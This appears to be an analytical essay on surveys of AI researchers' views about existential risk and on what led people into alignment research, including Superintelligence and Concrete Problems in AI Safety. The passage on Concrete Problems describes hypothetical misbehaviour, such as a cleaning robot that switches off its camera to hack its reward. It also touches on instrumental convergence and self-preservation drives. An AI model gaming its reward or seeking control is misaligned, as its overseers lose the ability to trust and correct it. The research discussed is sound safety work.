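About 83% of the people contacted did not reply to the 2022 survey, so its results could be far from the views of the whole group. Among respondents, 58% called Russell's problem at least very important. If nonrespondents were half as likely to do so, the true share would be 0.17 × 58% + 0.83 × 29%, or about 34%.

Grace and colleagues answer that such response rates are normal for large surveys of experts, which is true but doesn't make the sample representative. They give better evidence by comparing 369 respondents with 589 people who did not reply. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. Most of these characteristics had little connection with answers about when human-level AI would arrive or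 how good the outcome would be. For example, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, as did 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations.

The 2016 survey had a similar gap. Respondents averaged about 2,700 citations and 8.6 years in the field, while non-respondents averaged about 4,500 citations and 11.1 years. Grace and colleagues called these differences small in their 2018 paper, though neither is likely to be due to chance.

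Citations and gender are poor guides to whether worried people were more likely to reply, which is what matters most here. The organisers kept the invitation vague, saying in 2023 that the topic was the future of AI progress, and offered everyone $50. They also point out that only 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, but their tables show that 1,113 respondents, or 40% of the sample, had thought about them "a lot" or "a great deal".

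It is unclear how far such people's views differ from other respondents'. In one table, 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. In another, the median for both groups is 5%. The tables contradict each other, because a group in which 71% answer above 10% must have a median above 10%. If the first table is correct, a survey that attracted too many interested people would overstate concern considerably.

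### Framing

Small changes in wording changed the forecasts a lot. In 2023, respondents put human-level AI 17 years away when asked for the year by which it would have a 50% chance of existing, but 34 years away when asked how likely it was by given years. In 2022, respondents gave a median 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. Others were asked about the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI, and their median was 10%, although this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

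Katja Grace, who led the surveys, thinks such forecasts are only weak evidence about the future, as Wiblin and Harris (2018) report in *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn’t a great guide*. That is less of a problem when the aim is to find out what researchers believe, but it does mean that a figure like 5% shouldn't be treated as an opinion respondents had settled on before the survey.

The question on Russell's argument asks for a verbal rating rather than a number, which may make the answers more stable, but another weakness is that respondents read the case for the problem, presented under the name of the field's best-known textbook author, without any objections. A version without Russell's name, or with a paragraph from a sceptic, would show how much this affects the answers. In 2023 the organisers ran a similar test on the question about safety research, showing half the respondents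 an extra example about reducing bias in AI, and the answers hardly changed.

The wording on Russell's argument stayed the same from 2016 to 2023, so if it pushed respondents towards agreement, it probably did so to a similar degree each time. The framing is therefore more of a reason to doubt the level of agreement in any one year than to doubt the rise between 2016 and 2022.

### The organisers' interest in the result

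Four of the five authors were connected with the surveys. Bostrom ran the first one with Müller, and Ord helped write its questions. Three of the five organisers of the 2016 AI Impacts survey worked at Bostrom's institute, and they thanked him for inspiring it. The value-misalignment argument came from Russell. Grace and colleagues thank Tegmark for help with the later research. The funders included Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk.

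People who believe in a danger have a motive to find that experts agree with them. To guard against this bias, the organisers registered their 2023 analysis in advance and published the data. They also reported results that don't help their case, such as the fall in the share of respondents choosing the top answer, and the finding that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

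Surveys by people with other interests would be a better check, but none has repeated the question. The nearest comparison is a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors by the Generation Lab, a polling company. In that poll, 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. This is similar to the AI Impacts result on outcomes, but it does not show whether the professors accepted Russell's argument.

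### No question about reading

AI Impacts never asked its respondents what they had read. Its closest question was how much they had thought about human-level AI and its effects, which they could have done after reading Bostrom, watching a film or talking to a colleague. Etzioni named *Superintelligence* in his question but didn't ask whether the fellows had read it. A 2024 survey at University College London did ask about familiarity with safety concepts.

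The omission matters more than usual because the survey itself explained the argument. Someone who had never heard of any of the five books could read Russell's excerpt in the survey, find it convincing and choose "very important".

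## How well AI researchers know the arguments and which texts persuade them

No survey has directly measured how many AI researchers have read *Superintelligence*. The share who recognise its main ideas by name gives a rough upper limit, since anyone who has read the book with care should recognise them. Most researchers have heard of AI safety, but in one recent survey only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, one of the book's main ideas. It is harder to tell whether reading about such ideas makes anyone more worried.

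### The ideas researchers recognise

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Field had invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

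Respondents said whether they had never heard of each idea, had heard of it, knew a little about it, knew a fair amount about it or knew it well. The safety ideas included scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

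| Idea | Never heard of it or only heard of it | Same, academics only | Know a fair amount or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 30% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 63% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 80% | 8% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% | – |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% | – |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% | 26% | – |

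The abstract of Field's paper misleadingly gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That is the share who knew the idea at least fairly well, and another 16% knew a little about it. The share who had heard of it must be higher than 37%, but the exact figure is unclear because Field combines "never heard" with "only heard".

Bostrom spends much of a chapter of *Superintelligence* on the argument for instrumental convergence, and later discusses coherent extrapolated volition at length. If everyone who read those chapters remembered the terms, at most 37% of respondents read the first and at most 23% read the second. The real shares are probably lower, because people also learn these terms from papers, blog posts and colleagues. But some readers forget terms, and others stop before the later chapters.

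Researchers can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. At least 14% of respondents therefore agreed with something close to instrumental convergence while knowing little about the term.

The machine learning rows make this ignorance less surprising. More respondents knew about the alignment problem than about Markov random fields, a standard statistical model. Machine learning is a large field, and researchers are often unfamiliar with parts of it they don't use.

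A larger survey gives a more flattering picture, mainly because it asked about something broader. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report on 524 researchers who took part in autumn 2019, in the same survey that produced *Forecasting AI Progress*. They put a question about AI safety research to 284 of them, with a slider from 0 to 4:

- 3% chose 0, "not familiar at all"
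- 25% chose 1
- 32% chose 2
- 25% chose 3
- 15% chose 4, "very familiar", with having worked on the topic as an example

Respondents had just read a definition of AI safety research that included making systems robust and algorithms interpretable. Someone who had written a paper on images altered to fool a classifier could honestly choose 4 without having heard of Bostrom. The survey closed on 13 October 2019, within days of *Human Compatible*'s publication, so the answers can hardly reflect that book.

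### Why familiarity and concern go together

In Field's survey, the people who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less inclined to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

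The link is weak, with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation). Some comparisons also rest on very few people. Field reports that 29% of those familiar with instrumental convergence expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others, but the familiar group had only about 23 members, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

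Even a strong link would not show that reading causes concern, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers, for example, know the terms because of their job, and many presumably took the job because they were worried.

Safety researchers could account for part of Field's result. The occupation percentages fit a total of 86 respondents, which would include eight safety researchers. On whether we can always turn AIs off, the safety researchers' average answer was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, too low for any of the eight to have agreed. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, and about four of them agreed. If all eight safety researchers were in that group, then four of the remaining 18 agreed, or 22%. The gap in agreement between familiar and unfamiliar respondents would then shrink from 26 percentage points to about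 19.

Zhang and colleagues found an even weaker link. Each additional point of familiarity was associated with an increase of 0.1 in the priority respondents wanted for safety research, on a scale from −2 to 2. That amounts to a difference of only 0.4 between the two ends of the familiarity slider, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### A randomised reading test

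The way to separate reading from prior interest is to let chance decide who reads what, and Field did this in the second part of the survey. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short texts, and then rated the statements again. The texts were:

- an excerpt from Russell's comment *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which the organisers of the AI Impacts surveys had also used
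- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies
- *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of AI in the near future
- a *WIRED* news article on preventing the malicious use of AI, which mentions neither human-level AI nor extinction and served as the comparison

None of the texts clearly changed how concerned respondents were. Their concern rose slightly on average, but the changes were too small to rule out chance, and the news article had much the same effect as the warnings. Respondents found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing of the four.

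The result is evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the argument. Field thinks researchers hold one of two fairly stable outlooks, seeing AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that may escape control, and interpret new texts accordingly. Free-text answers give this some support. One respondent complained that a text extrapolated from a graph in a way that anyone "with a scientific brain" would reject.

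But the test was too small to show that reading has no effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, answers varied so much that a comparison between two groups of 22 would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading narrows that margin, but the test could still miss a modest effect. The texts were also meant to take less than five minutes to read, so they are a poor substitute for a book that takes many hours.

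### An hour of conversation

Longer conversations may be more persuasive. Vael Gates's *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* describes interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, talked to each of them for 40 to 60 minutes, set out some reasons to worry about advanced AI and asked what they thought. Nearly all the researchers had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before.

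About three quarters of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. In Field's survey, conducted after ChatGPT's release, 67% knew at least a little about the alignment problem, and the share among academics was slightly higher. Awareness appears to have grown substantially, but the growth is hard to measure because the samples and questions differ. All five books were already on sale by the time of Gates's interviews, so any rise since then is more likely due to ChatGPT and the publicity around it than to the books.

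Gates put two arguments to the interviewees, one close to the value-misalignment argument and the other close to instrumental convergence. At some point in the conversation, 55 people called the first argument valid, although some of them also raised objections. Thirty of the 55 had not heard of AI alignment before. A few of these 30 may still have read *Superintelligence*, since Bostrom mostly writes of the "control problem" there, but many probably accepted the argument the first time anyone explained it to them.

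People who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments, a link Gates calls weak but fairly robust. Sympathetic researchers also tended to have more influential publications and to work at higher-ranked universities, which is evidence against the view that only poorly informed researchers took the arguments seriously.

Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees five or six months later, and 82 replied. About half (51%) reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work because of it. None of that 15% had said in the interview that they were interested in working on alignment.

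These results look much better than those of Field's reading test, perhaps because an interviewer can answer objections. They are also more prone to inflation, because there was no comparison group and the interviewer was the one who asked whether the interview had mattered. A "lasting effect" could also mean that somebody became less worried. The recruitment email did not mention AI safety, which should have kept worried people from being overrepresented, but Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied and that those who did were disproportionately friendly, sociable people with time to spare. Such people may be unusually willing to tell an interviewer that the conversation affected them.

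*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022), which contains 11 of the interviews, prompted a rare exchange about one of the books. A commenter wrote that many AI researchers they had met had read at least part of *Superintelligence*. Gates replied that most interviewees from the conference sample had not heard of alignment or thought much about the world 50 years from now. The commenter may have known an unusual group of researchers.

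In *Current Issues in AI Safety*, David Krueger recalls that the book got the attention of machine learning researchers about a decade earlier, but that they were "very hostile to the idea at the time". Krueger, a machine learning researcher, was already worried about existential risk by then, so he may have noticed the hostility more than most.

### The texts researchers preferred

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, compared eight introductions to AI safety. They chose 28 researchers at random from people who had published at three leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and had them all read or watch the same items in a set order. A few items had one or two more readers. The researchers rated each item from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

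Four of the items were written pieces by the AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt, Sam Bowman, John Schulman and Russell. Three were talks by Gates, Christiano and Carlsmith, and the last was an article by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. In the table, 1 is the highest rank, and items with the same rank did about equally well.

| Item, in overall order | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
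|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | 4 | – | 4 |
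| Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | 5 | 3 | 5 |

None of the five books was among the eight texts. The closest was Russell's comment, which came fifth. Gates and Burns had chosen short items, disproportionately ones written for machine learning researchers, so they were unlikely to include a book. Gates did recommend some of the books elsewhere. For a talk about the interviews, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) listed *Human Compatible*, *The Alignment Problem* and *The Precipice* as readings, with technical readings under a separate heading.

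Gates and Burns concluded that researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers. In written comments, readers asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or extinction. *Superintelligence* has most of the features they disliked. *Human Compatible*, and perhaps *The Alignment Problem*, might do better with this audience.

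Still, the ranking doesn't quite establish why researchers preferred some items. A commenter on the study pointed out that Cotra and Carlsmith, whose pieces ranked lowest, also discuss existential risk most directly. Readers may have disliked the conclusion rather than the style, and it isn't possible to separate the two with these eight items. The items also came in a set order, so earlier ones may have affected opinions of later ones. Gates, whose talk ranked second, also helped to run the study.

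The ratings measure whether researchers approved of a text, not whether it persuaded them. A researcher could enjoy Steinhardt's posts because agreeing with them requires only a small change of mind, and could dislike Carlsmith's talk but keep thinking about it for months. The commenter suggested asking how far each piece had shifted readers' views on existential risk, which would have been more useful.

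### What worries researchers most

None of this shows how much the dangers in the books matter to researchers compared with other problems. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked researchers the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They ran the survey in June and July 2024 and published these results in March 2026.

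O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey, but the surveys they analysed came from 4.3% of those invited. The question about respondents' greatest worry received 3,718 answers. One researcher sorted the first tenth of these into categories, and the team revised the categories. Each answer could then be placed in up to three of them.

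| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise the last figure and call it a corrective to the focus of "AI safety" on speculative, long-term risks. The figure is low, but even the most common worry came up in only about one answer in nine. Existential risk came up nearly as often as bias, which is much more prominent in public debate about AI.

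Worries related to the books also total more than 3%. Besides alignment and control, the relevant categories were advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and the disempowerment of humans (1.0%). All five add up to 12%, which is a maximum because some answers fell into several categories and not everyone who mentioned advanced AI was afraid of losing control of it. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, agrees in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

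About half of respondents thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Only 5% of this group put existential risk or alignment first, compared with 1% of the other respondents.

### How the surveys fit together

The result from University College London seems to clash with the AI Impacts surveys, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. O'Donovan and colleagues blame the earlier surveys for asking for probabilities, which they say treats researchers as forecasters with special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind those surveys focuses on existential risk. But the London team was not neutral either, since it began with the view that the field of AI safety gives existential risk too much priority.

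Both sets of answers can be accurate because the questions differ. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and is almost certain that AI will flood elections with false videos may well name misinformation as their greatest worry. If every AI researcher answered this way, surveys would find a median estimate of 5% for extinction, and nobody would name it as their greatest worry.

Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern within a single survey. Their respondents rated, on a scale from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues over the next ten years. Making sure that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" scored 2.35, between somewhat and very important, but ranked tenth, below criminal justice bias, self-driving car safety and privacy.

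The surveys also reached different people. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at leading AI venues, while O'Donovan and colleagues included social scientists who study AI and researchers in other sciences who only use it. These two groups may have less reason to think about superintelligence, but nobody has asked the same sample both questions.

The low share of researchers who named extinction as their greatest worry still counts against the view that their probability estimates show they accept Bostrom's or Ord's priorities. Both philosophers multiply the chance of a disaster by how bad it would be. On that reasoning, a 5% chance of extinction outweighs nearly every other problem with AI, so researchers who gave that estimate should have named extinction as their greatest worry. Most researchers either don't weigh risks this way or don't take their own 5% estimate very seriously.

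## Books and technical papers as routes into alignment research

Few AI researchers name extinction as their greatest worry, but some have changed careers because of it. Alignment researchers explaining how they entered the field credit student groups, career advice and conversations more often than books. Some mention *Superintelligence* or *The Precipice*, and a few call one of them decisive. They mention technical papers less often as a reason for joining, though the papers gave those who joined something to work on.

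### The agenda papers

Late in 2014, within months of *Superintelligence*, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI published the first technical agenda paper, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. They asked how to build a system that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals formally, and how to keep the system cooperating with programmers who want to correct it. Much of the work they proposed was in logic and decision theory. A later agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), notes that Soares and Fallenstein's research directions did not directly address either the modelling of human thinking or AI that serves several parties at once.

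*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which *AI Magazine* had printed in 2015, gave a much broader list. Its three authors drafted it with input from people at a conference that year, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on it. Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute. The paper came out after *Superintelligence* but before the other four books, including Russell's and Tegmark's own.

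Russell and colleagues discussed jobs, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy alongside the technical problems. They also restated the value-misalignment argument in terms that software engineers already used. A proof that a program is safe has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a proof can still do harm if the assumptions φ are false, or if it satisfies ψ but ψ was the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong requirement, taken from Russell and Norvig's textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again.

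Researchers could find that problem interesting without believing in superintelligence. For the long-term part of the agenda, Russell and colleagues asked readers to accept only that human-level AI had a non-negligible chance of being developed, and they compared a modest investment in research to home insurance.

Two papers followed in June 2016. The one on assistance games, by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, is not a list of problems, but it gave researchers a formal model to extend, and the off-switch paper built on it the same year. In the other, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

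- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns points for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and can't ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it takes habits learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

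Three of the six authors, including Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at Google Brain. The others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

Two of the six, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, also helped write *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021, with Dan Hendrycks as first author. Alignment was one of the paper's four headings, alongside robustness, monitoring, and the use of machine learning to make the systems around AI safer, for instance through better cybersecurity.

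### From a broken vase to an experiment

Side effects are the closest of the five problems to the books' argument, because the damage comes from something the objective leaves out. Suppose the robot has to carry a box across a room. The straight path, through a vase, takes 10 seconds, and the way round takes 14. If the robot loses a point for each second, it breaks the vase to save 4 points. Its designer can fix this by deducting 5 points for a broken vase. But the room also has walls, sockets and many other things that nobody thought to set a penalty for damaging.

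Amodei and colleagues therefore consider penalising change in general. In the crudest version, the robot loses points in proportion to *d*(*sᵢ*, *s*₀), the distance between the room's present state and its starting state. This protects the vase, but the distance also grows when somebody moves a chair, which gives the robot a reason to interfere by putting the chair back or stopping the person from moving it.

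A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The person would have moved the chair anyway, so the robot isn't penalized for that, but it is penalized for breaking the vase, which would have stayed whole. Standing still is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops moving while it carries a heavy box may drop it. The result also depends on how the difference between rooms is measured, because a room with a spinning fan can count as never changing or as constantly changing.

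Another option is to penalise the robot for gaining influence, which bears on instrumental convergence. Researchers already had a measure called empowerment, the amount of information, in bits, that an agent's possible actions can carry into its future surroundings. An agent locked in a small room would gain empowerment by getting the key. Amodei and colleagues show why minimising empowerment would fail. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can only press it or not. If somebody is writing down everything the robot does, its empowerment is at its maximum, even though it may be affecting nothing that matters. The penalty might also lead the robot to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

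"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests a simple experiment. A researcher builds a small simulated world in which an agent has to move a block past many vases, and rearranges the vases at random for every run so the agent can't memorise a route. The researcher then tests whether an agent with a general penalty learns to avoid the vases without being told to. If it does, the researcher tries richer environments and then entirely new tasks.

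A student could run the first stage, count the broken vases with and without the penalty, and write up the difference. The proposed penalty could do badly, which is much of what makes this an experiment. But a toy world with a few vases is weak evidence about a machine far more capable than its designers, and a penalty that works there might fail against a system clever enough to find loopholes in it. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their suggestions for side effects and reward hacking exploratory and saying that good methods would not replace extensive testing.

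### What *Concrete Problems* says about Bostrom

Amodei and colleagues cite *Superintelligence* in their introduction mainly to explain why they take a different approach. They write that public discussion of accidents has concentrated on "extreme scenarios", such as a superintelligent machine with a badly specified objective. They think researchers can discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

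Near the end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" returns to Bostrom's side of the field under the heading "Futurist Community". It credits his institute and MIRI with studying several of the same problems, but describes MIRI's work as more philosophical and not much focused on modern machine learning. It presents its own work as an empirical study of practical problems.

The paper by Amodei and colleagues is closer to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* than its wording suggests. They cite a 2012 piece by Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute, for the idea of limiting an agent's impact, and they thank Ord and Dewey for discussions. They also expect their research to help with long-term risks as well as short-term ones. They seem to have accepted much of Bostrom's account of the problem but rejected the way he presented it, perhaps partly because they knew how other machine learning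 researchers would react. But Armstrong's piece came out two years before *Superintelligence*, so they could have learned of the idea without the book.

### Surveys of people already in the field

The most detailed survey of what draws people into alignment research also covers other fields. In autumn 2020 the funder Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked, or were interested in working, on threats to humanity's long-term future. Their fields included AI safety, biosecurity and recruiting for effective altruism. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whose careers its advisers considered especially valuable, and 217 responded. It paid $200 for completing the questionnaire, which probably took about three hours. Open Philanthropy reports that 39% of respondents had a doctorate or were working on one, and 68% had studied science, engineering, mathematics or computing.

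Without a list to choose from, respondents first described what in their lives since their teens had most increased the good they expected to do. They picked the four most important factors, and later rated 34 named organisations, authors and meeting places on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot".

Eli Rose, who ran the survey, lists seven influences that scored highly on many of his measures, including the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. The published results give no figure for Bostrom alone and don't separate *Superintelligence* from his articles.

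Written work as a whole had a modest influence. Among the 34 named influences, books, blogs and articles got 20–30% of the credit and organisations got 60–70%. Respondents gave 867 answers to the open question, and Open Philanthropy could match about 38% of them to a particular person, organisation, text or meeting place. Written works made up about 15% of the matched answers, or roughly 6% of all 867. Most of the other answers were things like a supportive family or an open-minded temperament.

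Open Philanthropy also asked respondents how they had first come across effective altruism and related ideas, including Bostrom's ideas on existential risk. About a quarter had heard of them from a friend, partner or relative, 4% through a school or university class, and fewer than 4% through Bostrom's work. His writing still ranked among the strongest influences overall, so it presumably worked best on people who already knew something about the subject.

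The survey was too early to measure the influence of three of the books. Rose thinks most of the influences it recorded date from 2015 to 2018, before *Human Compatible* was published. *The Alignment Problem* came out while people were still filling in the questionnaire.

The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a similar survey in 2023. A staff member published some of the results in 2026 in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The table shows how many of the 329 respondents named each influence, unprompted, among their top four.

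| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Writing by the philosopher William MacAskill | 17 | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors | 6 | 2% |

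At most 24 respondents, or 7%, put Bostrom or Ord among their top four influences. More people named Yudkowsky, who wrote none of the five books, than Bostrom and Ord combined. Russell, Tegmark and Christian do not appear in the published list, which goes down to influences named by five people.

Both surveys probably exaggerate the effect of groups and programmes, because Open Philanthropy funded many of them and found some of its 2023 respondents through them. Prompting can also make a large difference. In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences on their own. Bostrom and Ord each got their 4% without a list, so that figure is less affected by prompting.

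No later survey appears to have published figures for individual books. According to the 2026 post, more newcomers now discover AI safety directly instead of through effective altruism. The recent popular texts it mentions, including Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are newer than the five books. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years. Books that had been on sale for years are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

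### How individual researchers came in

Personal accounts make it easier to distinguish a book's influence from that of other people. Around 2022, Nonlinear, an effective altruism organisation, published short career histories of 11 people in AI safety, based on interviews. Three said *Superintelligence* had been particularly important in their decision to work on the subject, and three said the same of writing by 80,000 Hours.

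The clearest case is Alex Turner, who read *Superintelligence* in 2017 while doing a doctorate in AI on an unrelated topic. The book convinced him that safety was a big problem. He worked through the mathematics MIRI recommended, got to know people in the field and won an internship at Russell's centre in 2018. He then changed his research topic and supervisor. Stephen Casper moved from biology to statistics and machine learning after reading the same book. Scott Emmons had wanted an academic career since school, and *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours got him interested in safety.

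*AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 proposal to have two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, moved Ethan Perez's work towards safety. He read it partway through his doctorate, after 80,000 Hours had pointed him towards machine learning. Vael Gates, who later interviewed 97 AI researchers, came to the field through Russell's centre, where people were working on AI safety. Gates was studying neuroscience at Berkeley and found the centre through an interest in computer models of thought.

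Some of the 11 could not have started with any of the five books. Justin Shovelain was reading Yudkowsky and others on a mailing list in about 2003, and Ramana Kumar began reading LessWrong around 2008. Ondrej Bajgar is harder to classify because Bostrom influenced him indirectly. As a student he read a long article on the blog *Wait But Why* that drew on Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He decided that AI was going to be hugely important, so he studied machine learning, but not safety. He began to worry later, when he saw at the big AI conferences how fast the field was moving and how little attention people there paid to the long term.

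In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, describes his route into alignment research without mentioning any of the five books. At 14 he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, which led him to LessWrong and effective altruism. He still found AI safety "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours put him in touch with people doing practical work in AI laboratories. In 2020 he nearly took a job at a trading firm, but chose a year of safety internships instead. He then joined Anthropic, where his mentor was Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*.

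The same post includes three people who received or read one of the books early on. An AI model wrote their career summaries, and they then described in their own words what had mattered most. Marius Hobbhahn received *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015 and later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Gabriel Wu, now on OpenAI's alignment staff, received *The Precipice* when he started at Harvard. Neither mentions the book among his most important influences. Hobbhahn names grants, MATS and people he looked up to, and Wu names the students who kept urging him to apply for things. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, ranks *The Precipice* second, after his university's effective altruism group. He says the book convinced him that AI was the most pressing existential risk and that he should work on it immediately.

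These cases suggest that surveys can understate the books' influence. If a student group gives a new member *The Precipice* and the member later credits the group, the survey doesn't count the book, although it may be why the student stayed. Surveys can also overstate that influence. Hobbhahn already had one of the books in 2015 but did not start safety research until 2022, so a good deal else must have happened in between.

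### The readers nobody surveyed

None of these researchers describes being put off by one of the books. This is very weak evidence that the books put no one off, because anyone they had put off for good would have been unlikely to end up in the field. Nonlinear and Rose both warn about this survivorship bias, and Rose calls the 2020 survey "primarily data about success stories".

None of these surveys measured how many AI students read *Superintelligence*, or what the readers who didn't enter alignment research did afterwards, so they can't show what share of its readers the book recruited or how many it put off. If 80 alignment researchers said the book brought them in, they could be one in ten of 800 student readers or one in 500 of 40,000. They would give the same answers even if the book had also persuaded several thousand other students that the subject was silly.

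The 2020 survey recorded some milder dislike from people who had stayed despite it. Respondents could say that an influence had hindered them, but for nearly all influences these answers made up less than a tenth of the points awarded. Organisations and texts linked to the rationalist community around LessWrong drew negative reactions more often than others.

Readers who left are more likely to be found outside the field. David Krueger recalls that machine learning researchers were very hostile to *Superintelligence*, and his recollection is the closest thing to direct testimony about the book. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer about a more general distrust, which she compared to the suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She was not talking about a book, and she also says AI safety is now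 a very popular topic in computer science departments.

A university group that gives books to new students could easily get better evidence. It could give them to a random half of the students who want one, then check a few years later how many in each half had gone into the field and how many thought it a waste of time.

### Did the books recruit the authors of the papers or delay them?

One view is that people came to alignment research through the books and then wrote the papers. Turner fits this view well, since he became interested through *Superintelligence* and later led the paper that states Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence mathematically. Ngo suggested that paper to his students alongside Bostrom's chapter.

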